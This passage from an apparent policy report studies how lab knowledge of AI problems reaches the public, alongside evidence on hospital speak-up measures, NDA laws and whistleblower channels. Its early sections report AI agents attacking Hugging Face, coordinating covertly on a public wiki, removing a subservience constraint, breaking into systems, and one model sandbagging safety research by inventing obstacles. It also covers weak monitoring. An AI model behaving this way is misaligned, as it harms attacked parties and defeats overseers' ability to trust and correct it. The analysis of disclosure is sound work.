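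Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned about the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan writes that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, which goes further than the Reuters story.

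OpenAI may have known before August. According to Willison's chronology, the agents' activity started on 24 May, surged on 16 June and dropped to zero on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Nolan reports that it stopped soon after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers inferred employees had found the agents and shut them down. Seetharaman and Satter place the visits after the episode, so the order isn't certain. If the inference is right, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were coordinating on a public website several days before the alert of 27 June. That person might have been a junior researcher whose discovery never reached management.

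OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story came out. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was a case of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web considers this a serious argument in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, because the attack on Hugging Face harmed another company's security, while the wiki looked more like a research finding.

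A weakness of this argument is that outsiders learn a lot from a second, similar incident about how often things go wrong, even if they may learn little about what can go wrong. Someone who thought the message board in July was a freak event should have become much more worried when they learned that agents had done something similar on a public website for weeks.

Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. OpenAI's reply of 31 August mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but Casar (2026) complained that the reply didn't describe or count them. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but didn't say when, so a regulator may have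 known before the public did.

The wiki is therefore the clearest case of a company withholding information. Employee silence explains little of it, because several insiders talked to Reuters. One staff member had also told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI (Blumenthal, 2026).

After the wiki story, other people began searching too. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that they had found more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data. Most of these finds were just a handful of posts, and volunteers could not trace most of the sites to any company. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes the activity as closer to spam than hacking, and reports OpenAI as saying that its wider review had found nothing as severe or as large as the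 Hugging Face attack. Anyone who attributed all the sites to OpenAI might have overestimated its share of the problem.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's private report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a smaller case. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

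Anthropic itself withheld the examples. Its staff had written them down and its managers knew about them, so neither employee silence nor ignorance explains the omission. Anthropic may have had a good reason. If the examples showed what its monitors tend to miss, publishing them could have helped someone evade those monitors.

The public had been too optimistic about the monitoring, but not necessarily about the overall risk. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. So the public's error probably mattered little in July 2026, but it will matter much more if models become capable enough that safety depends on the monitoring.

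Readers still can't see the examples. They know from METR which way to adjust their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, but not by how much.

### Economic research that nobody else has seen

OpenAI denies the 2025 allegations that it held back unfavourable economic research. Outsiders can't yet test them because nobody has published a comparison of what the researchers wrote with what the company released.

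If the critics are right, the company withheld evidence here too, because the researchers had done the work and told their managers about it. The public would then be too optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. If OpenAI is right, the unpublished work may have been weak or unfinished.

Withheld economic research probably distorts public beliefs less than withheld safety tests do. Economists elsewhere can study wages and employment without OpenAI's help, while hardly anyone outside the company can test a model it hasn't released.

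### When labs publish their own bad news

Labs also publish embarrassing findings that outsiders would have struggled to discover. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told the work was improving capabilities. An older model showed almost no gap.

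OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so the company could easily have remained unaware of it. But staff noticed it, and the company investigated and published a result that makes its own model look untrustworthy for the work meant to keep later models safe. This is strong evidence that labs don't hide everything unfavourable.

OpenAI's September disclosures are weaker evidence because the company made them under pressure. On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki story, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing a new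 process for reporting safety issues internally. Outsiders might have learned about the six cases later, or never, if nobody had found the wiki.

Anthropic itself was mostly unaware of the break-ins by its Claude models until shortly before it disclosed them. It announced the first three about a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident. Within weeks, Meta also said that one of its models had broken into a real system during testing. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own records, which would make disclosure valuable beyond the information it contains.

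The problems labs admit to may not be typical, since companies may prefer to publish ones they have already fixed or ones that make interesting research. Even so, labs do publish some bad news, and outsiders who assume they publish none will tend to be too suspicious of a lab that reported nothing because it found nothing.

### Mostly too low, but by how much?

Later records showed that outsiders had underestimated how many agents attacked Hugging Face and how often OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised message boards. They had also overestimated how well Anthropic monitored its models. Each of these errors made a lab look safer than it was. The fuller records also showed that some worries were mistaken, such as the idea that the agents were mainly trying to deceive people.

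These cases can't give a reliable average error, because they have the same selection problem as the hospital inquiries. Investigators and reporters are probably more likely to reopen an incident if the first public account badly understated it, which makes the typical error look larger than it is.

The public record is also biased in the opposite direction. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, and outsiders found the wiki because anyone could read it. The alert of 27 June left no trace outside OpenAI, and it became public only because a much more serious incident followed. Other labs may have had alerts that no serious incident followed, and outsiders have no reason to ask about them. Any such alerts are missing from the public record entirely, which is a larger error than those described here.

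Most of these cases also come from OpenAI, which had a serious incident, invited investigators in and employed people who talked to reporters. If none of this had happened at a company, outsiders would see no gap between what it said and what it knew, even if the gap were large.

OpenAI's new framework could allow a better measurement. An evaluator with access to the company's internal incident log could pick twenty entries at random and check what, if anything, the public knew about each one three months after staff first recorded it.

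## Which measures inside organisations make staff speak up?

A company can train its staff, change how its meetings run, appoint someone to receive concerns or open a hotline so that its leaders hear sooner about problems staff have noticed, such as the message boards at OpenAI. These are all speak-up measures, which are rules, roles, channels or training meant to raise the reporting rate. Nobody seems to have published a test of one at an AI lab. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and, for hotlines, from large American companies.

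### Four ways to measure success

Researchers have judged these measures by whether people say they are willing to speak up, whether observers see them doing so, whether they file more reports, and whether fewer people get hurt.

Staff saying they would speak up is the weakest evidence that a measure works. In a Swiss trial summarised in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, Stutz and colleagues randomly assigned operating-room staff to learn about hygiene through a simulation (54 people) or a video (31 people). Neither method significantly improved hygiene knowledge or psychological safety. The simulation group reported more willingness to speak up, but it also liked its training much more, and people who enjoyed a course may overestimate how readily they will speak up afterwards. Much of the research has only this kind of evidence. The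 studies listed in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (2023) are mostly questionnaires that staff filled in once.

Observing whether people speak up gives better evidence, but researchers usually do it in simulations, where no patient can die and objecting to a boss has no lasting consequences. Counts of reports come from real work, but they can also rise because there are more problems to report. Reducing harm is the ultimate aim. However, a programme can save lives without making staff speak more freely, so studies that measure harm often reveal the least about silence.

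### What the reviews found

*Educational Interventions Affecting Medication Error Reporting by Healthcare Professionals* (Monshi, Jalal and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, examined courses meant to get hospital staff to report medication errors, a fairly easy kind of speaking up. In the studies reviewed, staff reported more errors and filled in the forms better, and education worked better combined with other measures than alone. But Monshi and colleagues recommend randomised trials and better courses, and say that staff need regular reminders to keep reporting.

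It is harder to tell a senior colleague that he is making a mistake. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a review of 11 studies on training nurses to be more assertive about medical errors. The nurses spoke up significantly more after training, but their attitudes and confidence did not improve. This is quite encouraging, because it suggests people can learn what to say without first feeling more confident.

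Broader reviews are less positive. *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) found 34 studies, most with inconclusive results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020) found mixed results across 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up. Actual results could be worse, since a hospital has little reason to publish that its course changed nothing.

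### Fifty minutes of training

The best-known randomised test of training found no significant effect. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) studied 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. Of these, 35 took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and 36 took it afterwards. During the simulation, each anaesthetist had a reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. Those trained beforehand did not speak up significantly more in any of the three situations.

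The most common obstacles the anaesthetists described afterwards included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. The engineer who wonders whether her 80% result comes from a bug faces the first obstacle, and an assertiveness workshop wouldn't help her find out whether her script works.

The workshop could have had a modest but useful effect that the trial by Raemer and colleagues was too small to detect, so their conclusion that education alone "was ineffective" is a little too strong. If half of the untrained group had spoken up, about 73% of the trained group would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant.

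An earlier simulation study by Pian-Smith and colleagues did find an improvement. But according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, the researchers had told participants that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up. People who know that a simulation is about speaking up will probably speak up more than they would at work.

### Briefings in the operating room

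The strongest evidence that a measure of this kind reduces harm comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) used data on 182,409 operations to compare 74 hospitals that went through a team training programme with 34 that had not yet done so.

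Each hospital prepared for two months and then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings after them. Over the next year, the programme's staff called four times to coach them.

Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations at the trained hospitals, and from 15 to 14 at the untrained ones. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Neily and colleagues estimated an 18% fall at the trained hospitals (95% confidence interval 9 to 24%). They estimated a 7% fall at the untrained hospitals, but the interval ran from a 20% fall to a 6% rise.

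The trained hospitals started with more deaths, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. When the researchers compared hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was still about 50% greater at the trained ones, although the interval ran from 10% to 107%. Each extra quarter in the programme was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. This is weaker evidence than a random order of training would have given, because regional directors chose their preferred dates according to how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that spent longest in the programme may have been the keenest to improve.

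It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from people speaking up. In their final interviews, only 35 of the 74 trained hospitals reported better communication in the operating room, while 49 reported better efficiency. Some briefings revealed that a patient was taking blood thinners or that the right size of implant wasn't available, but a nurse doesn't need much courage to answer a question about an implant.

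In a Swiss programme, surgeons hold the briefing during the operation. At a natural break, the surgeon takes 30 to 90 seconds to explain the current status, the next steps and any likely problems, and then invites questions and concerns. *Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes* (Tschan, Keller and colleagues, 2021) compared patient outcomes in the nine months before four hospitals adopted these briefings with outcomes in nine months afterwards, using data on 7,745 patients.

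Infections, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome, barely changed (9.8% before the briefings and 9.6% after). Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, and unplanned repeat operations from 6.4% to 4.8%. After adjustment, there was about one fewer death for every 185 operations, but the confidence interval ranges from one in 96 to about one in 3,300. There was no comparison group, so other improvements at these hospitals over the same period could explain some or all of these changes.

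Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, studied the same programme. They asked staff after 371 operations whether they could have raised an issue at any time without hesitation. On a seven-point scale, the average answer rose by 0.37 for scrub technicians, 0.34 for anaesthesia staff and 0.28 for circulating staff, who work away from the operating table. It didn't change for residents, who are doctors still in training. The improvements were small, on scores already close to 6, and the researchers didn't measure whether staff actually raised more issues.

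A researcher also attended these 371 operations, and the surgeon held the briefing in 96% of the operations that took place after it was introduced. In the larger study, staff recorded a briefing in only 61% of operations. Missing paperwork explains part of that gap, but surgeons may also skip briefings when nobody is watching.

An AI lab could easily copy the idea. At a launch meeting, the project leader would describe what the tests had and hadn't covered, say what might be wrong, and ask each person in turn for doubts. The engineer could then report her 80% result without interrupting, and staying silent would mean deliberately hiding it. It is unknown whether this would work as well for a decision that takes weeks as for one operation.

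### The checklist that stopped working

The history of the surgical checklist shows how a good result can disappear when a measure becomes compulsory. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues published a study of eight hospitals in different countries that had started using one. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, even though staff didn't complete every item.

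Hospitals in Ontario then adopted checklists under a government policy. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with about 106,000 in the three months after. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

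Checklists may still be useful. The confidence interval for deaths in Ontario runs from about a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out a drop close to the near-halving of 2009 but only just includes the 18% fall at the veterans' hospitals. Three months may also be too short for people to change how they talk to each other.

The eight hospitals in 2009 had more deaths to prevent, and their staff were taking part in a study, whereas a team in Ontario could satisfy the policy by ticking boxes. Patient Safety Solutions mentions a debate over whether the 2009 improvement came from the checklist or from the accompanying change in culture. If the culture was responsible, requiring the checklist would not be enough, because a government cannot require a change in culture. The veterans' hospitals also had to use briefings, but they got a day of training and a year of coaching.

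### Leaders who admit their own mistakes

Few field experiments have tested what leaders can do to make staff speak up. In one, the organisational psychologists Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2021) randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for criticism and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety was higher in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but asking for it had no lasting effect. Judging from later interviews, leaders who asked had often become defensive or failed to act on the answers.

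This is one experiment, and it measured how safe people felt rather than what they reported. But it fits Morrison, See and Pan's finding that powerless employees withhold less from a supervisor who seems open. It also suggests that "my door is always open" is a weaker message than a manager might think, because the manager risks nothing by saying it. A head of safety testing who begins a meeting by describing a flaw that someone found in her own last evaluation takes a small risk before asking staff to take one.

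### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England has run the largest scheme that gives someone the job of hearing staff concerns, though it wasn't designed as an experiment. After Francis's 2015 review, every NHS trust had to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian.

Staff who get nowhere with their manager, or are afraid to try, can talk to the guardian in confidence. The guardian can't order a manager to act, but tries to make sure that someone responds promptly and tells the staff member what happened. Guardians also look for what stops people from speaking up and record whether anyone has suffered for doing so.

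*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022), the national evaluation of the scheme, draws on interviews with 87 guardians, 116 further interviews and in-depth studies of six trusts. It found that trusts had set up the role so differently that several versions existed under one name. Many guardians lacked the time to respond to concerns properly, let alone analyse them for patterns. Jones and colleagues conclude that comparing guardians' effectiveness means little unless researchers account for these differences. The main study of the scheme therefore doesn't establish whether guardians raise the reporting rate, or by how much.

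Guardians are still short of time and support. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) records 184 support calls in the year to March 2026. About 37% came from guardians who needed help in their role, often because their leaders gave them too little backing or protected time.

Staff brought 7,087 cases to guardians in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. The network grew faster, from about 200 guardians in 2017 to 1,519 in March 2026, so cases per guardian fell from roughly 35 a year to roughly 25. Many of the newer guardians work in small organisations such as hospices, which may explain the fall. The number of cases then stopped growing, with 18,113 between April and September 2025 compared with 18,163 in the same months of 2024.

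Most of these cases were about how people treat each other. Inappropriate attitudes and behaviour featured in 42% of them, and patient safety or quality in 17%. In 2.6% of cases, staff reported having suffered for speaking up. Only about three in ten gave feedback, and 74% of those said they would speak up again.

Guardians can make speaking up safer, but the NHS staff survey shows that many staff doubt it will change anything, which is a bigger problem. In 2025, 71% of staff said they would feel safe raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address it. For concerns in general, the figures were 62% and 48%. The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest in five years.

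The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, closed on 30 June 2026. Penny Dash had recommended the closure in a July 2025 review of patient safety for the government. The guardians themselves remain. The Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (2025) confirmed that the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 would still require them.

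According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England now hosts the basic training, collects the data and advises guardians. Individual organisations are responsible for the rest. The public national register of guardians and the Office's programme of reviews, which had examined groups such as temporary workers, have both closed. In the Office's last review, about 60% of temporary workers said they felt they had no voice in the NHS.

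The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts had warned of a "chilling effect". Some feared that guardians would be reluctant to seek advice from a body that also acts as a regulator. NHS England replied that it would keep its support for guardians suitably separate from its other work with whistleblowers. As of late 2026, it is too early to know who was right.

### Is a rise in reports good news?

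Suppose a hospital's guardian receives 20 cases one year and 40 the next. Problems may have doubled from 200 to 400 while staff kept reporting 10% of them, or problems may have stayed at 200 while staff went from reporting 10% to reporting 20%. The first would be alarming and the second would be a success, but the guardian's records would look the same.

A third possibility is that staff have started taking concerns to the guardian that they used to raise with their managers. Cases would then rise because staff had lost trust in their managers, even if the number of problems and the overall reporting rate stayed the same.

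Cases brought to guardians rose by 87% between 2021/22 and 2024/25, but the survey showed that by 2025 staff were less confident about speaking up than at any time in the previous five years. The National Guardian's Office tended to treat high case numbers as a sign of willingness to speak. That may be partly right, but if growing trust were the main reason for the rise, we would expect staff confidence to have risen too. Wider awareness of guardians, or more problems at work, would fit both sets of figures better.

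Changes in how people count concerns make this worse. Jones and colleagues found that guardians varied in how they had adapted the national guidance on counting concerns. The Office introduced a new records system in April 2025, and NHS England has paused national data collection from general practices and private providers for 2026/27. A fall in the national total for that year could mean only that fewer organisations are included.

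Reports can rise because staff trust their organisation more or because there are more problems. The most direct way to tell which is to find out how many problems there were. A random audit, like those of American hospitals described earlier, can estimate this. An AI lab could also plant problems. It might tell staff that some evaluation reports will contain deliberate, harmless errors, insert 50 a year, and count how many are reported. If staff report 10 in the first year and 25 in the second, reporting has improved, even if the number of real problems has changed. The result would apply best to errors in documents, since a planted error doesn't put anyone's career at stake, as a delayed launch might.

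### Hotlines in American companies

US law has required public companies to have an internal reporting system for accounting concerns since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems, on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies.

About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity, 12% misuse of company assets, 8% workplace safety and only 0.7% accounting. NHS guardians also hear more about colleagues' behaviour than about patient safety. If a lab opened a hotline for reporting dangerous models, most of the messages would probably be about other things, and the lab would need someone who can recognise the few that are about dangerous models.

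Companies whose staff used their internal reporting system one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the following three years. These figures come from an earlier version of the study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The researchers found no sign that companies with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators.

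This is good evidence that a high number of reports is not mainly a sign of a bad company. If it were, the companies with the most reports should have had more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think the reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive.

But the study can't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies each receive 100 reports and 10 lawsuits, while badly run ones receive 50 reports and 14 lawsuits, because good managers advertise the hotline and avoid getting sued. More reports would then go with fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch controlled for various differences between companies, but it is hard to measure how conscientious managers are. Their results suggest that management quality affects hotline use, since companies with weaker governance were less likely to use their systems actively. A company could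 run a better test by advertising its hotline at randomly chosen offices and comparing the outcomes with those at its other offices.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that learns of a complaint early might avoid being sued by fixing the cause or just by pacifying the person complaining.

Some hotlines may not work. For *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. At about a fifth of them, he ran into an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. Any lab could check its own hotline this way in an afternoon.

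### Who has to make the first move?

Some of these measures are structural. Scheduled briefings and checklists that everyone answers make a conversation happen whether or not anyone feels brave. Training depends on individual courage, because someone who has taken the course still has to decide to interrupt a surgeon. Guardians and hotlines are in between, because the organisation provides somewhere to go and usually some protection, but a worried employee has to get in touch first.

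Structural measures have the best evidence of reducing harm, partly because hospitals already count deaths after surgery, while nobody routinely counts the patients a guardian saves. However, a briefing that brings out concerns about the team's task is much less likely to bring out suspicions about the person running it, so staff also need someone outside the team with whom they can raise those suspicions.

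| Measure | What researchers measured | Result | Strength of evidence | Depends on courage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-minute workshop | Observed speaking, in a simulation | No significant difference | Randomised, but only 71 people | Yes |
| Assertiveness training for nurses | Speaking-up behaviour | Improved, but confidence did not | Fair: 11 studies | Yes, though practice helps |
| Courses on reporting medication errors | Reports filed | More reports, especially alongside other measures | Weak: reviewers want randomised trials | Partly |
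| Team training with briefings | Deaths after surgery | Down 18%, compared with 7% at untrained hospitals | Fair: large, with a comparison group, but not randomised | Little |
| Briefing during surgery | Deaths, infections, ease of speaking up | Deaths 1.6% to 1.1%, infections unchanged, ease up about 0.3 points out of 7 for most staff | Weak to fair: no comparison group | Little |
| Checklist in eight hospitals | Deaths after surgery | 1.5% to 0.8% | Weak: no comparison group | Little |
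| Checklist across Ontario | Deaths after surgery | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | Fair: very large, but only three months either side | Little |
| Leaders sharing criticism of themselves | Psychological safety | Higher a year later | Fair: one randomised field experiment | The leader's, at first |
| Freedom to Speak Up Guardians | Cases raised | 7,087 to 38,158 a year | Very weak as evidence of an effect | Partly |
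| Internal reporting systems | Lawsuits and settlements over three years | 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements with heavier use | Weak: an association only | Partly |

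## Which laws and outside channels bring information out?

A company can hold good briefings and run a working hotline, yet still keep everything it learns to itself. Legislatures can get information to a regulator or the public by limiting the contracts that keep staff quiet, banning retaliation, paying people who report wrongdoing, or giving them somewhere outside the company to report it. Researchers have tested most of these measures on ordinary employers, often by comparing US states that changed their laws with states that didn't.

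### When three states limited NDAs

Jacob Hilton signed a public letter soon after OpenAI released him from his exit agreement, but one person's decision can't show how much such agreements discourage people from speaking publicly in general. A law that limits these agreements is a better test because it frees many people at once.

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), the study closest to the question, examines laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California, New Jersey and Illinois brought in these laws between January 2019 and January 2020. California's is the broadest, because it covers any unlawful act in the workplace and applies to contracts that people had already signed. All three laws also protect people from retaliation and still let companies protect trade secrets.

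The researchers looked for an effect in millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate their employer from one to five stars. An earlier draft, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), describes the comparison. They compared industries within each state because the three states also passed other workplace laws at about the same time, such as new rules on harassment training, which may have made jobs better and so affected ratings. About 70% of workers in finance had signed an NDA, compared with 41% in construction, so a law that limits NDAs should affect finance more, while the other laws should affect both about equally. But finance might have been getting worse everywhere, so they also subtracted the change in the ratings gap between these industries in the other states.

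Suppose ratings in California fall by 0.10 stars in finance and rise by 0.02 in construction, so finance falls by 0.12 relative to construction. If finance falls by 0.04 relative to construction in the other states, the remaining 0.08 counts as the effect of the NDA law. The draft's estimate implies an effect of about that size for these two industries.

The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the final results. The average rating fell by about 6%, mostly because companies that already had low ratings received even lower ones. This widened the spread of ratings among companies in the same labour market, which makes it easier for job seekers to tell good employers from bad ones. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, which would add four or five reviews per 1,000 to the draft's figure of about 19. The section of reviews on employers'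 drawbacks got about 8% longer, while the section on their good points stayed the same length.

Reviewers also became less likely to hide who they were. In the draft, 16% of negative reviews left out the writer's job title, and the laws reduced this by about 3.6 percentage points. This is probably the most informative result, because people who criticise an employer usually hide more about themselves. If workplaces had simply got worse, that could explain more negative reviews, but not why reviewers hid less. The fall in concealment therefore suggests that they were less afraid.

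The size of the fall in ratings is less certain than its direction. NDAs covered between 41% and 70% of workers in every industry studied, so the average effect relies on the assumption that the pattern continues down to industries with no NDAs. A simpler comparison in the draft, between industries with many NDAs in the three states and the same industries elsewhere, shows a fall of only 1.2%. Sockin and colleagues think this is too low because the other new laws were pushing ratings up, which is plausible. They also reran the analysis 500 times, each time pretending that three randomly chosen states had passed the laws. In 5% of these runs, the imaginary laws appeared to lower ratings by more than the real ones had, so chance is hard to rule out completely with only three states.

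News coverage of NDAs explained 20 to 30% of the effects in the draft. Workers tend to believe a contract binds them even when it doesn't, so a law limiting NDAs may achieve little if nobody tells them about it.

### Could reviews reveal an unsafe lab?

Harassment is in some ways easy to describe in public, because the victim knows that it happened and can write about it without revealing a trade secret. The engineer, however, isn't sure her 80% result is right, and she can hardly explain it without describing a confidential test. Glassdoor's form asks people not to post trade secrets or confidential information. Her company may also have broken no law, in which case these three laws wouldn't clearly protect her.

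She could still write that managers at her lab ignore bad test results or let launch dates override safety work. If many of her colleagues independently wrote the same, outsiders would have good reason to worry, given what Probst found about lax supervision and unreported accidents. But star ratings would be a poor guide to safety, because someone with interesting work, pleasant colleagues and $2 million in shares might give five stars to a lab that barely monitors its models.

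Small labs may also try harder to prevent bad reviews, since Sockin and Sojourner found that higher ratings brought in more job applications only at smaller firms. A small firm can probably guess more easily who wrote a review.

### Reporters and safety inspectors

Journalists can check a story and give much more detail than a reviewer. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, counted business-press articles about 2,293 US public companies from 2018 to 2021. After the same three laws took effect, companies based in those states received about 0.24 more articles per quarter than comparable companies elsewhere, an increase of about 6% on the average of 3.9. News about lawsuits, crime and corporate social responsibility increased, while financial news did not change. We would expect this pattern if the laws were responsible, because they cover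 misconduct and not financial secrets.

The evidence that employees supplied the extra stories is weaker. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for phrases such as "people familiar with the matter". Articles that cited employees or anonymous sources increased by 0.015 per company per quarter (one more article a year for every 17 companies), which is only about 6% of the total increase. Employees may also have given reporters leads that the articles don't mention.

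The extra non-financial news was concentrated among companies with many employees, and all of it was about companies that already got a lot of press. Frontier labs also get a lot of press, so in this respect they resemble the companies where the laws seemed to matter. The study allows for trends within each industry and finds an increase in all three states, which makes it less likely that the extra news came from journalists' growing interest in large Californian companies.

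Staff also seem to have contacted regulators more. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that laws limiting NDAs led to significantly more whistleblower-initiated inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Sockin and colleagues estimated in their 2022 draft that inspections prompted by complaints rose by 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The pandemic had also given workers new reasons to complain, which could explain some of the increase.

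deHaan and colleagues found that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs, which suggests that the increase in inspections didn't reflect more dangerous workplaces. Perhaps employers fix more problems once their staff are free to talk about them. They also found that companies filled their vacancies faster after the limits took effect.

Limiting NDAs can also have drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) covers more than 50,000 venture-backed startups between 2014 and 2022, when fourteen states limited NDAs on sexual harassment or discrimination. Startups in those states hired about 8% fewer women, with the drop mainly in junior jobs, apparently because employers came to see hiring women as a legal risk. They also promoted more women to management. If AI labs reacted the same way to a law protecting safety researchers, they might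 avoid hiring people who seemed likely to complain.

California's STAND Act limits secrecy in settlements of harassment and assault claims. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that the Act did not cause the dramatic harms its critics had predicted.

### Making dismissal less likely, or less costly

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Many states have made an exception, forbidding employers to dismiss people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury at work. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that this exception substantially reduced injuries. It isn't clear how much of the reduction was due to whistleblowing. If injured workers can safely claim compensation, accidents become more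 expensive for the employer, who then has a reason to prevent them even if nobody contacts a regulator.

A state can also reduce the income workers lose when they are fired, without forbidding the firing. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied changes in US states' unemployment benefits and reported in 2021 that workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA when benefits became more generous. States don't usually raise benefits in response to safety problems at particular workplaces, so this is useful evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet. In the earlier model, higher benefits reduce *C*, the expected cost of speaking.

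Unemployment benefits typically pay a few hundred dollars a week for about six months, so they would make almost no difference to an AI researcher who could lose $2 million in shares. A comparable measure for her would have to replace the shares or stop the company from taking them away.

Neither kind of protection helps an employee much if she expects the regulator to ignore her. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, cite surveys in which 39% of employees who had experienced misconduct at work lacked confidence that anyone would treat their concerns fairly or take them seriously. They examined whether publicity could change this. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which safety violations to announce in a press release, so chance largely determined which cases near the cutoff got one.

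After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. Inspections and detected violations also rose, and injuries fell. The effect was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme or described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported. Press releases cost little, and these results suggest that a regulator of AI labs should announce when it has acted on a tip, provided the announcement doesn't reveal who sent it.

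### Paying for information

Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of the penalties their information leads to, if those penalties exceed $1 million. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. This total doesn't measure how much the rewards achieved, because the SEC would have discovered some of the cases anyway.

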